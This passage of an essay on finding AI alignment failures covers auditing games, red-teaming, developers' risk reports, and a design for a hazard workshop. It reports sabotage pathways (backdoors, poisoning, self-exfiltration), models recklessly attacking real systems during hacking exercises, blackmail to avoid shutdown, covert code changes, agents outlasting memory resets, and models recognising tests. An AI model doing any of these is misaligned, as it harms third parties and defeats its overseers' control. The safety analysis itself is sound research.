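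Automated versions allow many more trials. *AuditBench* (2026), by a team including Arthur Conmy, describes 56 language models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that examined only a model's behaviour, using other models to generate a wide variety of questions for it. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings sometimes helped too. Varied questioning therefore seems to help, at least for an automated auditor, but a human team might ask many different questions and still interpret all the answers in terms of the flaw it already suspects.

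Some tools that performed well on their own didn't help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. Similarly, hazard prompts might work well when a researcher applies them carefully but add nothing in a workshop, where participants may ignore them as some of the code reviewers ignored their checklist.

Auditing games are easier than real searches in one important way, because the auditors know there is a flaw to find. Auditors who have found nothing therefore have a reason to keep looking, whereas a reviewer of an ordinary product may conclude that it is safe. As in a premortem, being certain of a failure may help people explain it. The auditors can also stop after finding one flaw, while a real model may have several or none. Including some models without a planted flaw, and telling the teams that some have none, would make the game more realistic and show how often auditors raise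 false alarms.

These tests are also limited because people invented the flaws. Marks and colleagues built theirs around biases already known to researchers, so a well-read auditor might have suspected something similar. In *AuditBench*, success also varied greatly with how the behaviour was planted. Models trained on documents written for the purpose were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. A flaw that arises by accident in training could be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted flaw, so an auditor's success rate in a game can't be used to estimate how many real alignment failures the auditor would catch.

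### Assigned categories and open exploration

Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, raises the same question about prompts. An organiser can assign each tester a category, such as privacy or fraud, or let testers explore freely. Zhou and colleagues argue that automated red-teaming depends on threats defined in advance and therefore often misses harms that arise from interactions between people. This is a plausible argument for open exploration, but they didn't test it by comparing the two approaches. Outsiders also have little to compare, because confidentiality agreements generally hide companies' red-teaming practices, according to a review that Govers and colleagues cite.

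An organiser has to trade coverage of known kinds of failure against the chance that someone looks into an unlisted one. Suppose 12 people test an agent that has six known kinds of failure and one that nobody has listed. If the organiser assigns two testers to each known kind, nobody is left to look into the unlisted one. If the testers instead choose for themselves, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking into any particular obscure kind, the chance that at least one looks into the unlisted kind is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. But the same figure applies to an obscure kind that is on the list, so open exploration would leave that one unexamined more than half the time.

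The organiser could also cover every known kind of failure by assigning one tester to each and leaving the other six free. The chance of reaching the unlisted kind would then be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. These figures assume that testers choose independently and that assigned testers look only for their assigned kind. If the free testers have all read the list of known failures, their choices may be more alike, which would make the 26 percent estimate too high.

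## What AI developers' own risk lists caught and missed

Some AI developers publish lists of the risks they expect and later disclose what went wrong. Comparing the two is a test like an auditing game, except that nobody planted the failures. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has published several versions of its list since 2025, along with accounts of its own failures.

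### From nine pathways to eight

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They analysed nine threat pathways, in which a model might:

- do poor work across safety research in general;
- sabotage particular pieces of safety research;
- hide back doors in code for a future misaligned model to use;
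- poison the training data of future models;
- leak the company's secrets in order to harm it;
- copy itself out of the company and operate independently;
- keep running inside the company without authorisation;
- sabotage research at other AI developers;
- sabotage decisions in major governments.

In the full report, Anthropic calls these the most salient pathways and adds a section on "other pathways", which serves as a residual branch. Anthropic kept the scope narrow, leaving out flattering users and writing code that merely passes the tests because these forms of misalignment aren't sabotage. Two colleagues reviewed the report, as did METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR saw unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, which led to several revisions.

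The list in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has eight pathways and no longer includes leaks. Anthropic had earlier described leaks as both the pathway it was least able to rule out and the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm. That distance would be a sensible reason to drop leaks from a list of routes to catastrophe, but the risk they pose remains and is now outside the list.

Anthropic's rating of the overall risk rose as its models improved. In February, the rating was "very low but not negligible". In a later report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic still rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August 2026, the rating was "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that the latest rise reflected incidents in cybersecurity tests, although its own arguments probably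 still supported "very low". Anthropic therefore allowed for some errors that its analysis didn't capture.

### Covered and uncovered risk

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic treats the risk outside its list as a separate quantity. It divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts, which can be written as

total risk = *C* + *U* + *E*

Covered risk, *C*, comes from accidental misalignment that does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk, *U*, comes from accidental misalignment that does harm through some other pathway. The last part, *E*, comes from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model.

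To analyse covered risk, Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The numbers in the table are invented, but they roughly follow Anthropic's verbal ratings.

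| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unknown, in many situations | 0.01 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unknown, in particular situations | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Covered risk is then 0.5. Total risk is 0.6 if uncovered risk is 0.1, and 2.5 if uncovered risk is 2. The table can't show which is right, because each row is based on a pathway that Anthropic has already described.

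Anthropic deals with *U* in section 2.13, "Threat modeling is sufficient". It says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. For each pathway, it believes either that the harm is unlikely or that it would detect and limit the problem in time. If the list is nearly complete, low risk on each pathway means low risk overall.

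The argument depends on how good the search for pathways was. The section is about two pages long, while the six claims about covered risk take up about 36. Anthropic also lists four limitations of its analysis: models may be better at hiding their actions than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It doesn't include the possibility that its list of pathways is incomplete. The fault tree experiments would lead one to expect this kind of omission, though a short section doesn't prove that anyone underestimated the risk.

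Beyond the list itself, Anthropic's most important general claim is that current models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If so, that weakness should also protect against many pathways nobody has listed, because a model attempting any plan that needs long concealment would probably slip up where staff could see it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that this kind of evidence is less reassuring about harm from a single action, which a model wouldn't have to hide for long.

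METR reviewed the August analysis in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. On this view, much of the present safety comes from limits on capabilities that Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase. The reviewers also call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

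### The held-out objection

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient. He considers the eight pathways useful and plausible, but argues that explaining how a developer has dealt with eight listed threats shows little about a ninth. He says the eight would be good evidence only if they were a "held out test set", meaning that the developer hadn't designed its safeguards with them in mind.

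The term comes from machine learning. To find out how a model will perform on new data, researchers test it on examples they kept out of its training, since a high score on the training examples may only mean that the model has memorised them. Similarly, a company that reads "poison the training data of future models" on its list will build a defence against poisoned data. If the defence works, that shows the company can deal with a threat it has thought about, but not how it would handle one it hadn't.

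Eight successes would be modest evidence even if Anthropic had held the pathways out. If threats are independent draws from the same pool, safeguards that fail against one unexpected threat in ten would still stop all eight 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). Safeguards that fail against three in ten would do so about 6 percent of the time. The threats a team can imagine are also unlikely to be representative of those it fails to anticipate.

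The objection is weaker against the general evidence. A model's inability to hide its reasoning should help against unlisted threats too, because Anthropic didn't design it as a defence against one particular pathway. The objection does undermine the inference that little else remains once Anthropic has dealt with these eight pathways.

Mowshowitz also criticises the August report's definition of "severe" misalignment, which covers only misalignment that could contribute to a priority pathway. Misalignment that did great harm by another route would not count, so the analysis of severe misalignment would exclude it. He notes that the analysis concentrates on intentional harm and sets honest mistakes aside. In February, Anthropic had allowed for models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The scope seems to have narrowed between the two reports, even as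 models took on more work.

### Flattery without a test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no dedicated pre-release test for it. The tests it did run looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

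The hazard was already familiar, so a longer list of hazards wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI needed a test for it whose result could delay a release. The closest thing to a warning came from testers who talked to the model without a specific question in mind, which is a reason to leave room for open-ended impressions. The more often testers have the same feeling about models that turn out to be fine, the weaker that reason is. If they have it with every release, OpenAI had less reason to act on it than it seems in hindsight.

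### A place missing from the list

Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the risk that people might use Claude to help make biological weapons, and describes filters that block dangerous requests. But Anthropic did not mention that such misuse could also happen on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors held 133 million conversations with models on those platforms without the biological weapons filters.

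This was a gap in safeguards against misuse by people, not an alignment failure, but it is still useful evidence about risk lists. Anthropic's list included the harm and the safeguard, but not every place that needed the safeguard. A taxonomy of harms wouldn't have helped, since "biological weapons" was already one of its headings. A diagram of everyone who can send a request to a model might have helped, but only if it included the contractors.

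### Exercises that were not offline

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. In some exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. Models looking for their simulated targets broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, a model published harmful code that 15 real systems installed.

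Neither Anthropic's risk list nor its routine checks revealed the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its records two days later and identified all three incidents the next day.

The speed of the search is strong evidence that specific prompts help. Once Anthropic's staff had a precise question, they found in about a day incidents that nobody had noticed for three months. The incidents involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six.

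The first search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting records for METR, and among them was a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, when researchers replayed the case of the harmful code with clearer signs that the targets were real,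 Claude Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had seen both tendencies before. One Claude model had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, and another had searched for users' passwords and other credentials without permission. Anthropic therefore says the incidents were more severe than earlier cases but not a new kind of misalignment. It also says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

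The behaviour was therefore known, but nobody had listed the situation that made it dangerous. A reckless model, an exercise that rewards breaking in, and an open connection are each easy to understand, but like the ferries and the anti-theft devices, they did damage in combination. None of the eight pathways describes this combination, because the models were attempting their assigned task and weren't trying to sabotage anyone's research or decisions. Anthropic wrote in July that exercises with only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and that it needed to change how it thinks about such threats.

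The incidents also expose a weak point in the argument from models' limited ability to hide things, which is reassuring only if someone is checking what the models do. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, yet the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could reply that it monitors its models more closely in ordinary internal work than it did in these exercises, and it has since tightened its monitoring of both.

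A similar failure occurred within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 forbidden actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of that model's 43 runs were affected. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code into the project of a developer unconnected to the test.

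AISI knew about the connection, so this looks more like a misjudgment of what a model would do with it than a failure to imagine the route. Timing also mattered, since OpenAI published its disclosure four days before the exercises began and Anthropic published its findings two days after they ended. Even a careful hazard list from early July would have been out of date by the end of the month. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access in these exercises.

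### Concerns that came before the evidence

Developers listed some concerns before there was evidence for them. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic predicted that models might soon be able to undermine its alignment tests on purpose. Before Anthropic had finished the report, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, which Anthropic called a warning sign. Anthropic added a note about this to the report, and in August 2026 it still listed the problem among its limitations.

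This is the best example in the record of a written concern that soon proved correct. It is weaker evidence that writing the concern down helped anyone notice the problem, because alignment researchers were already worried about models recognising tests, and Anthropic would probably have looked for the behaviour anyway.

Deliberate searches in simulated settings have also found failures before they did any known harm. In 2025, researchers reported that models in experiments would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since added four more case studies. In two of them, AI agents covertly changed code or mislabelled records to influence later results, which resembles Anthropic's pathways on sabotage and poisoned training data. A third, in which an agent helped users commit fraud, doesn't fit any of Anthropic's eight pathways. The search evidently went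 beyond Anthropic's list, and the resemblances don't show that the list guided it.

An outside reader can sometimes find a gap before an incident exposes it. Anthropic's February report discusses the danger that AI could rapidly automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's argument doesn't account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up this research well before automating all of it. METR found this gap by reading the argument, without a new experiment, which suggests that a review by people who didn't write the list is worth the small effort.

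The incidents of 2026 have also led to new tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the case in which a model published harmful code. Anthropic had failed to anticipate this hazard, but its staff can now measure it and track it from one model to the next. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

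That number may be misleading, because in the replays the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. AISI's own tests also found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute couldn't rule out that they were being cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. If the models were behaving better because they recognised tests, adding a past failure to the list of tests could improve scores without making the models any safer in the next unfamiliar situation.

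### Hindsight, disclosure and comparison

Whether a developer "missed" a failure depends partly on how broadly somebody describes it afterwards.

| Case | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update | Flattery: known | Flattery in this update: no dedicated test |
| Contractors' platforms | Help with biological weapons: listed | Help through these platforms: left out |
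| Exercises with open connections | Recklessness: known | Attacks on real systems during a supposedly offline exercise: not anticipated |

None of the three was novel under its broad description, but the developers failed to anticipate two of them under the narrow descriptions. Anthropic uses a broad description when it says that its incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. Broad descriptions are useful for research into causes, because one fix for recklessness might prevent many different accidents. Narrow descriptions are more informative for judging a hazard list, because listing "the model may be reckless" wouldn't lead anyone to check whether an exercise has an internet connection.

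Hindsight also makes the missing items look more obvious than they were. Almost anyone who has read about these incidents would now put "the test environment may not be offline" on a list. Before July 2026, the belief that it was offline would have been one of many routine assumptions about computer systems, nearly all of them correct. Judging the lists fairly would require considering what else a team might have listed at the time, including the many items that never led to harm.

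The record is also selective. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. The incidents might never have become public if Anthropic hadn't searched its records and published the results. A developer that never searches will appear to have missed nothing, so the number of published failures is a poor way to compare companies.

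Outside review only partly solves this. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

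A risk list's successes are probably even harder to see than its failures. If a pathway on the list leads an engineer to close a security hole, no incident follows and nobody writes a report about it. Incidents involve only hazards that the precautions failed to stop. A collection of incidents will therefore make almost any list look bad, just as a study of only the patients whom a vaccine failed to protect would make the vaccine look useless.

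No second team at Anthropic or OpenAI reviewed the same models without the company's list, so nobody knows whether a team listing hazards freely would have found the open connection. These hazards may have been hard to think of with or without a list.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires developers to look beyond a fixed list of risks. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety rules apply to the most advanced models, which could pose what EU law calls systemic risks.

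The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also list other risks that could stem from the model, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse the nature and sources of those risks and decide which are systemic.

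When compiling the list, developers have to consider what they know about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. Under that rule, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face should prompt every other signatory to consider whether its own test environments could fail similarly. The code also asks for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, so impressions like those OpenAI's testers had in 2025 have some formal standing.

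These rules combine named risks with a wider search, but let the developer choose how to search. The code includes no step in which staff write down their own ideas before seeing the named risks, and no separate count of hazards that fall outside them. A developer could produce a long list by sorting familiar risks under the five broad types, without anyone having thought of a new risk.

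## How a lab can run a misalignment workshop

Researchers have tested many parts of a hazard workshop, mostly outside AI, but no known trial has tested a complete workshop for finding alignment failures. A lab that wants to run such a workshop has to build it from these parts and accept that some steps are based on inference.

Suppose a lab is about to release a coding agent. The agent can read and change a company's code, run tests, install software packages from the internet, and put changes into production once an engineer approves them. The lab invites 12 people: four engineers who built the agent, two who use it every day, two security specialists, someone who worked on its training, someone who answers the alerts when production breaks, and two people with no connection to the project. Two facilitators divide them at random into two rooms of six, with a similar mix in each, and keep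 the groups apart until the break.

Groups of six are easy to manage. NIATx's *Nominal Group Technique How-To* (2025), a guide to a well-known method for collecting ideas, recommends five to ten people. Zhou and colleagues used lists from AI practitioners who had met in groups of four to seven for an hour and 45 minutes.

| Step | Minutes | What people do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 20 | Hear how the agent works, but not how it might fail | Mostly inference |
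| Free listing | 20 | Write down hazards alone | Experiments |
| Premortems | 15 | Explain, alone, a different failure each | Experiments on premortems; separate failures are inference |
| Pooling | 35 | Hear every hazard in their own room, without debate | Experiments |
| Break | 20 | Rest while the facilitators compare the rooms' free lists | |
| Prompts | 40 | Work in threes, with a different prompt for each three | Experiments on late cues; separate prompts are inference |
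| Residual branch | 25 | Look for what the list leaves out | Experiments show the problem; the remedy is inference |
| Transcripts | 45 | Read records of the agent's work | Studies of agents' logs |
| Tests and signals | 120, another day | Four people decide how to check each hazard | Mostly inference, from past incidents |

The main session lasts three hours and 40 minutes.

### Describing the agent without naming failures

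The briefing covers what the agent can read, change and run, who approves its changes, and what its logs record. It also covers what the agent's training rewarded, which a description of the finished product would leave out. The facilitators leave out past incidents and last year's risk ratings because these can anchor people's answers. For the same reason, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, gave experts background data only where a forecasting question would have been unclear without it.

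The description should list the permissions the agent actually has, which may differ from those in the design document. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first sabotage report, Bowman (2025) says that working with a real deployment dramatically changed the team's focus. A file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the nine threat pathways.

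People who have never done a premortem need a demonstration, but in a workshop on a coding agent, an example about coding agents would give them hazards to copy. Govers and colleagues began their workshops on chatbots and kidney allocation with a five- to ten-minute demonstration about a self-driving car. That example would also suit a workshop on a coding agent, although nobody has tested whether an example from a different domain causes less fixation in a hazard workshop.

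The facilitators also explain the whole schedule at the start, including the later session on tests and safeguards. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks, in which groups first proposed a use for AI and then discussed how somebody could misuse it. The organisers found that groups discussed the problems more candidly when they knew from the start that they would have a chance to fix them. An engineer may find it easier to criticise a colleague's reward scheme if the group will work on improving it next.

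### Writing alone, then explaining a failure

Everyone then lists hazards alone and in silence. They do this before seeing any prompts because early cues impaired recall in memory experiments, while late ones did no measurable harm. Halfway through, the facilitators mention that people usually list less than half of what matters to them. This warning helped MBA students add several items to their lists.

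For the premortems, each person gets a card describing a different outcome but not its cause. In one, the agent has destroyed a customer's data. In another, every measure of the agent's work looks excellent but the product keeps getting worse. In others, engineers have stopped reading the changes they approve, or the agent has damaged another company's systems. One person in each room gets Klein's open version and is told only that the project has failed, because the organisers can't write a card for an outcome they haven't imagined.

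Separate cards should keep people from all explaining the most obvious disaster. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, warns that testers who explore freely may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. But the benefit of using cards here is an inference, and a card could fix its reader's attention on what it describes. The facilitators also ask for at least one cause within the lab's control, since people who imagine failing tend to blame outside events.

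### Pooling without debate

The facilitator in each room collects the notes and reads them aloud, taking one from each person's pile in turn. People may ask what a note means but not whether it is right. If six people have nine notes each, reading all 54 takes 27 minutes at half a minute each. Because everyone has already finished writing, nobody loses an idea while waiting to speak, which was the main drawback of brainstorming aloud in laboratory experiments.

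As each hazard comes up, participants mark on a private sheet whether they had heard of it before that day. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) used a similar question in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* to record how novel each issue was to their panel. The marks show how much of what came up was new to the participants, though a hazard that is new to all but one person in the room isn't necessarily a novel failure.

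### Different prompts for different people

After the break, the facilitators form four new groups of three, mixing people from both rooms. One group gets a checklist of incidents at this lab and others. Another gets published threat pathways. A third applies STPA's four questions to each command in a diagram of the system. The fourth gets no prompt, but has the same extra time and another reminder that the list is probably incomplete. If the fourth group adds as many hazards as the others, the prompts may have helped little more than a second attempt alone would, although one group of three is too small a sample to settle this.

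Mylius gives examples of answers to the STPA questions for an agent with access to a company's code. Staff might shut the agent down too late after it tries to send code outside the company, or keep it shut down for too long. A command to erase the agent's memory might not work, or it might achieve little because the agent saved notes in ordinary files and reads them afterward.

Each group marks which of its new hazards came directly from its prompt, so the lab can tell whether the prompt also helped people find hazards it didn't contain. Giving everyone the same prompt would make this harder to judge and would probably make people's blind spots more alike.

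### An owner for the residual branch

People easily neglect "anything else" at the end of a long list, as they did with the pruned fault trees. The workshop therefore sets aside 25 minutes for it and puts one person in charge, preferably someone who didn't build the agent. That person asks what the diagram leaves out, such as the training process, contractors, test environments and other companies' software. Each participant tries to add two or three hazards that fit nowhere on the list, since asking for ten could leave newcomers overconfident in the list.

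The owner's job continues after the workshop. Each month the owner reads about new incidents and near misses, at the lab and elsewhere, and records whether the list would have led anyone to check for them. If it would not have, that is a reason to reopen the list. The owner also needs a small budget for tests that no listed hazard justifies, because otherwise the report will describe the residual branch but nobody will test it. These duties are inferences from how labs missed past failures, and no study has compared labs with and without such an owner.

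### Reading what the agent did

After two hours of imagining failures, participants read what the agent actually did. The facilitators choose 30 transcripts, 15 at random and 15 for something unusual, such as their length or the number of blocked commands. They remove scores, warnings and model names. Each participant reads five transcripts, spending nine minutes on each, and two people read each transcript. The facilitators ask them only what the agent did that they wouldn't expect from a careful colleague.

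Records like these have revealed behavior that was not visible in the scores. Researchers ran agents 21,730 times for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) and analyzed the logs with automated tools. Many agents had found a test's answers online instead of solving the problem, and some had used the wrong credit card to book flights. The logs also showed a serious bug in the software connecting models to one of the tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass-or-fail result can hide dangerous actions along the way.

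Thirty transcripts are far too few to catch a failure as rare as Anthropic's hacking incidents. The readers' job is to notice something worth searching for. The lab can then search all its logs for it, as Anthropic did once it knew what to look for.

### Turning hazards into tests and signals

A few days later, four people go through the list and give each hazard a test, a signal to watch, or both. For each signal, they work out who would see the behaviour, who that person would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman says these questions took up most of the work on Anthropic's report.

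| Hazard | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The agent rewrites tests so that broken code passes | Test: check its work with a second set of tests it can't see |
| The agent reuses an old approval for new code | Test: change the code after approval and see whether the agent puts it into production |
| Engineers approve changes without reading them | Signal: the share of large changes approved within a minute |
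| The agent keeps notes in files after a memory reset | Signal: new files that no task required |

Whether a test is enough depends on how often the failure would occur. If an agent does something harmful in 1 run out of 100, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 independent test runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence that the rate is lower than 1 in 100. If the harm occurs in 1 run out of 10,000, the chance of a clean result is about 90 percent, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a failure that rare.

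*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which harms are too rare for a given amount of testing to assess. It finds that eight sets of safety tests were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For those, a lab needs a signal to monitor while the system is in use and, where possible, a safeguard that works even if the signal fails.

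Outsiders should also review the workshop's results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to hold workshops with outside experts to find new catastrophic outcomes. The evaluation gives the developer some credit but distinguishes consulting experts while writing threat models from having them check the finished versions.

### Estimating what both rooms missed

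During the break, the facilitators compare the rooms' free lists, which participants wrote before anyone saw a premortem card or a prompt. Suppose one room listed 24 hazards and the other 20, with 8 on both lists. Together the rooms found 24 + 20 − 8 = 36 different hazards.

The lab can estimate the rest with capture-recapture, the ecologists' calculation from two rounds of trapping. Here, 8 of the second room's 20 hazards were already on the first room's list, or 40 percent. If the first room found 40 percent of all the hazards, its 24 imply a total of 60:

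*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 24 × 20 / 8 = 60

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hazards found by the first and second rooms, and *m* is the number found by both. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula by estimating the missing hazards directly. Sixteen hazards are only on the first list, 12 only on the second and 8 on both. If the rooms searched independently, about 16 × 12 / 8 = 24 hazards should be on neither list. Adding the 36 hazards found gives 60 again.

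With lists this short, the formula can be biased. A correction by the statistician Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving 25 × 21 / 9 − 1, or about 57. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person code inspections under 48 sets of conditions and found that this version worked best. Using it to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

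Somebody also has to decide which hazards count as the same. A generous judge who finds 12 matches would get an estimate of 40, while a strict one who finds 5 would get 96. Two people should match the lists separately and report both answers if they disagree.

Even with careful matching, the estimate will probably be too low, because some hazards are much easier to see than others. Suppose there are 60 hazards, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each room has an 80 percent chance of finding each obvious one and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each room finds 16 + 4 = 20 hazards, and the two rooms have 20 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.1² = 13.2 in common. The estimate is then about 20 × 20 / 13.2 = 30, half the true total. The overlap is large because both rooms found most of the obvious hazards, and it makes the search look nearly complete.

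Shared prompts have a similar effect. In the first example, suppose the true total is 60 and both rooms read a checklist of ten hazards that neither had found. Their lists grow to 34 and 30, with 18 in common, and the new estimate is 34 × 30 / 18, or about 57. They have now found 46, so only about 11 hazards appear to be missing when the true number is 14. This is why the comparison uses the free lists. Even those aren't fully independent if everyone works at the same lab and has read about the same incidents. The estimate could also be too high if one room had all the security specialists, because the lists would overlap less.

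Software inspection provides the best test of capture-recapture, because researchers can plant known defects in a document and count how many the inspectors find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used results from NASA professionals who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The standard formula's median error was an underestimate of 45 percent with two inspectors and 34 percent with three. Briand and colleagues found no formula satisfactory for fewer than four inspectors.

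If the workshop's estimate of 60 were 45 percent too low, the true total would be 60 / 0.55, or about 109. But routinely scaling estimates up this way is risky. When Briand and colleagues tried it for two inspectors, the variance of the estimates roughly tripled. Six people should also find more than a single inspector does, so the error in their estimate may be different.

For four or more experienced inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The workshop can use it too, since it has 12 private lists as well as two combined ones. The simplest version adds to the number of hazards found, *D*, most of the number that only one person listed, *f*₁:

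*N* = *D* + *f*₁ × (*k* − 1) / *k*

where *k* is the number of people. If 22 of the 36 hazards appeared on only one person's list, the estimate is 36 + 22 × 11/12, or about 56. Hazards that only one person noticed suggest that others have escaped everybody.

Planted defects may differ from real ones. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that arose naturally in documents from a student project course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. By 2004, software researchers had studied capture-recapture for a decade, but Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that it still needed experience from practical use.

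A lab should therefore treat a high estimate as a reason to hold another session, but should never treat a low one as a reason to stop. The formula can't count hazards that had no chance of being listed because nobody in either room could have imagined them.

### Nominal groups, Delphi and IDEA

The first hour and a half resembles the nominal group technique described by NIATx, where people write silently for 5 to 15 minutes, share one idea at a time, discuss what each idea means and then vote. The workshop leaves out the vote because a hazard that only one person understands would usually lose, though voting is a sensible way to choose a few ideas to try.

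In Delphi, people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own over repeated rounds. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reports that Delphi groups did better than simple combinations of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in 2, and better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and worse in 1. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Delphi is attractive for a lab whose reviewers can't meet, but these comparisons don't show whether it helps people imagine new hazards.

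IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each person researches a question and gives a private estimate, with lower and upper limits. The group then discusses the differences, everyone gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results mathematically, so nobody has to agree. Hemming and colleagues tested the method on 76 people in eight randomly chosen groups, who predicted 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. The pooled estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved them further.

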